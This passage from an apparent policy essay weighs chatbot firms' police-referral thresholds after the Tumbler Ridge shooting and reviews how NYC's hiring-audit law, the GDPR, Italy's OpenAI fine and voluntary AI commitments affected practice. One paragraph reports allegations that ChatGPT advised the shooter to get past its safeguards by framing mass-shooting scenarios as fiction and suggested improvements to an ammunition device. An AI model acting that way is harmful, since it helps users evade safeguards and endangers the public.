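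A supporter of mandatory reporting would reply that transparency leaves the decision with the company, which may not want to be known for calling the police, for commercial reasons. Publication also helps would-be attackers learn what to avoid typing. Other professions accept a duty to protect people from threats. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and makes that judgement about a few people in a career, whereas a chatbot company would make it about strangers, thousands of times a year, from text that may be fiction.

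### What a lower threshold would mean

OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models each week. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 of those users will attempt a serious attack in the coming year, and 80 of the 100 write something violent enough for the company to ban them. Suppose it bans 100,000 accounts for violent content, nearly all of which belong to novelists, teenagers showing off, people with disturbing thoughts and people who are angry but will never hurt anyone. The company must then choose which banned accounts to report.

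| Rule for reporting a banned account | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Others for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an imminent and credible risk | 30 | 1,000 | 33 |
| A lower threshold | 60 | 10,000 | 167 |
| Every banned account | 80 | 99,920 | 1,249 |

The share of reports that concern a real attacker is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of future attackers among the banned accounts, $s$ is the share of them that the rule reports, and $f$ is the share of everybody else that it reports. Here $\pi$ is 0.08%. The strict rule has $s$ at 37.5% and $f$ at about 1%, so 2.9% of its reports are correct. Under the lower threshold $s$ doubles to 75% but $f$ rises tenfold, and only 0.6% are correct.

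With the lower threshold, the company reports 30 more attackers and 9,000 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 300 harmless people for each additional attacker. If the police could prevent one in five of the attacks they heard about, 1,500 harmless people would be reported for each additional attack prevented. Reporting every banned account would add another 20 attackers and 89,920 harmless people, or about 4,500 for each additional attacker.

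Someone might reasonably accept 1,500 unnecessary reports to prevent an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. If 2% of the reports under the lower threshold were about Canadians, Canadian police would receive about 200 a year, which they could probably manage. The people reported would bear most of the burden. A calm visit from an officer might help some of them, but others could face a search, a frightened family, or an armed officer at the door during a mental health crisis.

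The table also leaves out the harm that could result from how people react to a lower threshold. Some people confide in chatbots because they can't afford a therapist, and they may stop if they think a dark remark will bring the police. People planning violence may switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see them. Both reactions would make the lower threshold less useful than the illustration suggests, since $s$ would fall as people learned about the change.

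### Fixing the chatbot instead of reporting the user

OpenAI may have to answer for more than how it handled reporting. In November the magazine Mother Jones, relying on several unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting scenarios of mass shootings as fiction, and that it later praised an ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements. If the allegations are true, the company could have prevented these answers without telling the police anything about her. Reliably refusing such requests protects the public with much less loss of privacy than answering them and then reporting the user.

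Proving what ChatGPT said still takes records, and OpenAI has resisted handing them over. When British Columbia announced its lawsuit, Sharma said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OIPC BC, the province's privacy regulator, was among the regulators that found in May that ChatGPT's development had broken privacy law. It also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

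In California, OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions were pending. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, but let the parties propose sealing conversations about making explosives and other weapons.

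This ruling intruded on privacy far less than the orders in the Times case, although it made the chats public. It concerned one user, who had died, and the chats were the subject of the lawsuit. The 20 million chats in the Times case belonged to living people whom nobody had accused of anything. Courts could reasonably demand more justification for bulk records than for the records of a person directly involved, and privacy claims from the people in the chats deserve more weight than the same claims from a company with its own reasons to keep the chats private. However, Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act could worry users in other cases, because it suggests that chats may lack a protection that email has.

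### What would help to settle where the line belongs

The most useful figures are ones that OpenAI and its competitors already have or could easily collect. Each company could publish how many accounts it bans for violent content, how many of those it refers to the police, and how many referrals led the police to find a real threat. Those figures would replace the invented ones in the table. Companies could publish them without reducing users' privacy, because they would contain no personal data.

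Researchers could test what a lower referral threshold would catch by applying the old and new criteria to accounts banned several years earlier and checking, under court supervision, which owners later committed violence. The company would have to keep the banned accounts, but it could delete everyone else's chats on the usual schedule. To measure the effect on people who confide in chatbots, researchers could tell a random half of a group of volunteers about the referral policy and compare how openly the two halves then discuss distress.

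The June 2025 decision needs a different test because everyone now knows the outcome. An independent reviewer could take chats from several attackers in different countries, remove identifying details, and mix them with chats from a few hundred banned users who never hurt anyone. Police officers, clinicians and threat assessors would then choose which users to report. If they chose the attackers and few others, OpenAI's old threshold was too high. If they chose attackers no more often than the other users, lowering the threshold would mostly send police to people who would not have hurt anyone.

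## Whether laws and public commitments change practice

OpenAI changed its rule for contacting the police within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although no law required it to. It could change the rule again without outside approval, which supporters of binding rules would say is the problem with leaving such matters to companies.

A company can ignore a law, argue that the law doesn't cover it, or win in court on a technicality. Several laws on data and AI have been in force long enough for researchers to check how companies responded. Other researchers have scored companies on how well they kept voluntary promises.

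### New York City's law on hiring tools

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of these tools. The law, Local Law 144, deals mainly with discrimination but also gives applicants some rights to information about their data. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it.

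The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses a covered tool to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. The employer must also give applicants at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, including which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask in writing what type of data the employer collects for the tool, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer has 30 days to reply, unless the answer is already on its website.

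The auditor compares groups of applicants by race and sex, using the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

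*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because most employers rent these tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's code or training data.

### How employers can rule themselves out

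The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview is therefore not covered, so whether a tool needs an audit depends on how the employer uses it.

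Employers can decide that they are exempt without anyone's approval. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. It also describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and the companies that make the tools.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results describe professional jobs better than work in shops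 or warehouses.

The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. Some of the other 95% may have been complying, because an employer doesn't need an audit if it doesn't use such a tool or uses one in a way that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

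The researchers call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count employers who comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. The size of the problem depends on a number that nobody has, the share of employers that used a covered tool:

| Assumed share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Number of employers | Share of those that published an audit |
|---|---|---|
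| 5% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

The published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the tools. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, so its lawyers may consider it safer not to publish.

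Only three notices mentioned what types of data the tools collected or used. Many students gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages, and applicants with less time are unlikely to do better.

### Two complaints in two years

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, which was unlikely to work well because an applicant who gets a rejection email can't see whether a tool produced it or how much weight the employer gave the score.

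In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary.

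City staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 companies, it found at least 17 possible breaches. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it would not have caught an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt.

A simple model of deterrence helps to explain why employers could ignore the law. Suppose an employer cares only about money. It will publish an audit if

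$$pF > c + \ell$$

where $p$ is the chance that the city catches a breach, $F$ is the penalty, $c$ is the price of the audit and $\ell$ is the expected cost of lawsuits that a bad result might invite. Penalties run up to $1,500 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. If the audit costs $20,000 and the expected cost of lawsuits is $80,000 (both figures are invented), the employer will publish only if it sees at least an 18% chance of getting caught. With two complaints in two years, the real chance was surely far lower. An employer that expects a good result has a much smaller $\ell$, which fits the shortage of bad results among published audits.

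The law still affected some employers in ways that a count of audits doesn't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One of the companies that replied to Wright's team used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, since human recruiters can also be biased and nobody audits them.

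RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of them. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement of consumer and labour rules generally. A new count of published audits would show whether any of these changes have affected compliance with the hiring law.

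### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR is a stronger test of whether laws change practice, because its fines can be far larger than New York's and every EU country has an authority to enforce it. The best evidence on its effects comes from economists and computer scientists who measured what firms and websites did before or after it took effect in May 2018. None of the studies described here covered AI developers.

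Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They compared firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States, using a method called difference in differences:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{EU}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{EU}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{US}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{US}}_{\text{before}})$$

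Here $Y$ is the amount of data a firm stores or processes. Subtracting the American change removes trends that affected everyone, such as falling storage prices. By this measure the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less.

This is good evidence that a privacy law can change what firms do, not only what they publish. But it doesn't show which data they gave up. A firm might have deleted old customer records, as the law intended, or moved some data to another provider, where the researchers could not see it.

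The effect on websites was shorter-lived. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 popular sites and the outside companies whose technology they used, for example to measure traffic or show advertisements. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites cut their use of these companies by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, and use remained lower only for advertising companies, the category regulators were watching most closely.

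Websites also complied with the rules in form but not in substance. Midas Nouwens and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), examined 680 British websites that used the most common consent pop-ups. Only 11.8% met the minimum they derived from European law, which included making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. These sites had a clear duty, but there were so many of them that regulators were unlikely to investigate any one.

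### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use the GDPR against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. At the end of March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age question and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

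After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the Garante's main finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March fault, explain its practices properly or check users' ages. It ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period concerned.

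The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten objections. The court accepted the first, which concerned whether Italy had the power to decide the case, and did not consider the other nine, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main European base in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the Garante began its investigation, so any national authority could act. OpenAI set one up in Ireland in February 2024, nine months before the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) summarises the ruling as a finding that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that OpenAI was innocent.

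The rule sensibly aims to spare a company operating in 27 countries from 27 conflicting decisions about the same product. But a company that can change its regulator partway through a case can make the first regulator's work useless. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is slightly too bleak, because in 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million.

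The ban of 2023 seems to have changed more at OpenAI than the fine did. The company lost a national market overnight and had new controls in place within a month. Some of those controls may already have been in development, but the ban very likely sped them up. The fine came 21 months after the fault and was no longer in force 15 months later. No court in the case has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on Europeans' chats.

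### Europe's plans to loosen its rules

In November 2025, while regulators were applying the GDPR to chatbots, the European Commission proposed to relax it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that also covers the rules on cookies, the AI Act and other laws. The AI Act amendments are now law, while the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

| | AI Act changes | GDPR changes |
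|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Council (national governments) | Final approval in June 2026 | Negotiating position agreed on 21 October 2026 |
| European Parliament | Adopted in June 2026 | No position by late October 2026 |
| Main effect | Delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations | Would make it easier to train AI on personal data |

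The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the simplified rules. The changes also restrict sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

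The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the existing definition. But the governments also agreed to provisions that would let developers use sensitive data, such as health data, in AI training if they apply safeguards. A company that trained on the partner's diagnosis could then rely on its safeguards instead of his explicit consent.

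The case for the changes rests mostly on cost. The Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Irish ministers, who led the governments' talks, said it would make European firms more competitive. The estimate by Demirer's team lends this some support, since the GDPR affected firms about as much as a 20% rise in the cost of data would have. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay gave the EU more time but did not fix this.

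Opponents think Europe is giving up protection without knowing the consequences. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, summarises a European Trade Union Institute study, which says the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. The study concludes that the changes would weaken employees' data rights, which Uber drivers have used to defend their working conditions. In *KI*, the Austrian campaign group noyb accuses governments of planning a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the governments want to make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

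*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry, meanwhile, complains that reform is too slow. Both sides can cite the finding that European firms stored 26% less data, which was a cost to the firms but gave the people in those files some privacy. The €5 billion figure counts only the savings, so it doesn't show whether the trade-off is worth making.

### Scoring companies against their promises

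In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts test its models for dangerous behaviour. They then searched the documents each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each part of a commitment that the documents showed it had kept. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

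The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, with 11 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the company scores it reports.

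Comparing this 53% with the 5% of employers who published audits in New York doesn't show that promises work better than laws, because Wang's team could give a company points for things it would have done anyway. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which is also advertising. Most companies scored full marks on labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them only because they made no models that generate either.

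The privacy score is even less informative. The commitment to "advancing privacy" didn't specify how, and the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against privacy. A company could therefore earn the point by publishing privacy research while training on its users' chats by default.

The score also misses work that companies did but never published. This may explain some of the zeros on security, since publishing security details helps attackers. The companies controlled all the evidence, so a firm with a large communications department had an advantage. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. They were also among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, so membership itself may have had little effect on their scores.

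The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, covering how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

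Some of that fall comes from changes to the test, which in 2025 added questions about data and monitoring and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also rewards openness whatever the practice, so a company that says it trains on every chat it receives can earn a point that a more careful but secretive rival loses. Still, companies make these disclosures voluntarily, and the 18-point drop suggests that they can stop when it suits them.

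### The Paris Call

The most recent large set of promises is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which noted that others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, but omitted Japan's Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

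The signatories affirm "responsibility and accountability for all actors in the AI ecosystem". Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, to be able to shut models down, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on how dangerous a model may be, and it does not mention privacy. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacks enforcement power.

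Wang's team recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at particular kinds of company, and open to public checking. The Paris Call does somewhat better than the White House commitments on the last two. It gives governments and developers separate duties, and its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, it would be much easier to compare companies. But each developer decides when outside testing is appropriate, much as each employer in New York decides whether it needs an audit.

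The declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether it has changed anything. It may still be hard to tell in a few years, because the declaration sets no deadlines and a company can always say it is still working on a promise.

### Which features go with compliance

Laws and public commitments appear more likely to change practice when they set a clear duty, someone checks compliance, and there is a penalty for breaking the rule. Even laws don't always have all three.

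| Rule or promise | Is the duty clear? | Does anyone check? | Cost of a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | No, employers judge whether it covers them | Rarely | Up to $1,500 a day | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| GDPR, advertising companies on websites | Fairly | Yes, more than for others | Up to 4% of turnover | Lasting reduction |
| GDPR, other outside companies on websites | Fairly | Seldom | Up to 4% of turnover | Reduction gone by the end of 2018 |
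| GDPR, Italy's case against OpenAI | Disputed for AI training | Yes | A ban, then a €15 million fine | New controls after the ban; fine annulled |
| White House commitments | No | Only outside researchers | Embarrassment | Average score of 53% |
| Paris Call | No | Nobody named | Embarrassment | Too early to tell |

The table can't show what causes compliance because it has only six rows, covering rules on different subjects, each with its own measure of success. Wang's team also note that there is little evidence yet on whether mandatory or voluntary rules work better for AI.

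The two rows on websites come closest to a fair comparison, because the law and the maximum fines were the same while regulators' attention differed. But advertising companies also depended more on personal data than the others, which alone could explain the lasting effect.

The strongest evidence that checking matters comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, just as New York employers choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which auditors no longer depended on the factory for their fee and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The same conflict of interest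 exists in AI, but the effect might be smaller there because a smokestack is easier to measure than a hiring tool or a chatbot's training data.

The evidence for clear duties is weaker, though it fits what Horstmann's team saw in the health app experiment, where many developers could name a privacy problem they had left in the code. A clear rule alone didn't make them fix it. In New York, the rule was unclear, so the city couldn't easily tell who was breaking it. Legislators could easily test whether a clearer rule helps by changing the definition to cover any tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score, and then counting published audits again.

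There is least evidence on whether the size of a penalty matters. OpenAI promised Canadian regulators a list of changes without paying a fine, and in Italy it made changes within weeks of a ban and then successfully challenged the fine. Companies may care more about keeping access to a market, or avoiding bad publicity, than about a sum they can afford. But both cases involve one company, at a time when it was unusually famous and governments everywhere were deciding how to treat it. A little-known employer in New York has much less to fear from bad publicity and may respond only to a fine it expects to pay.
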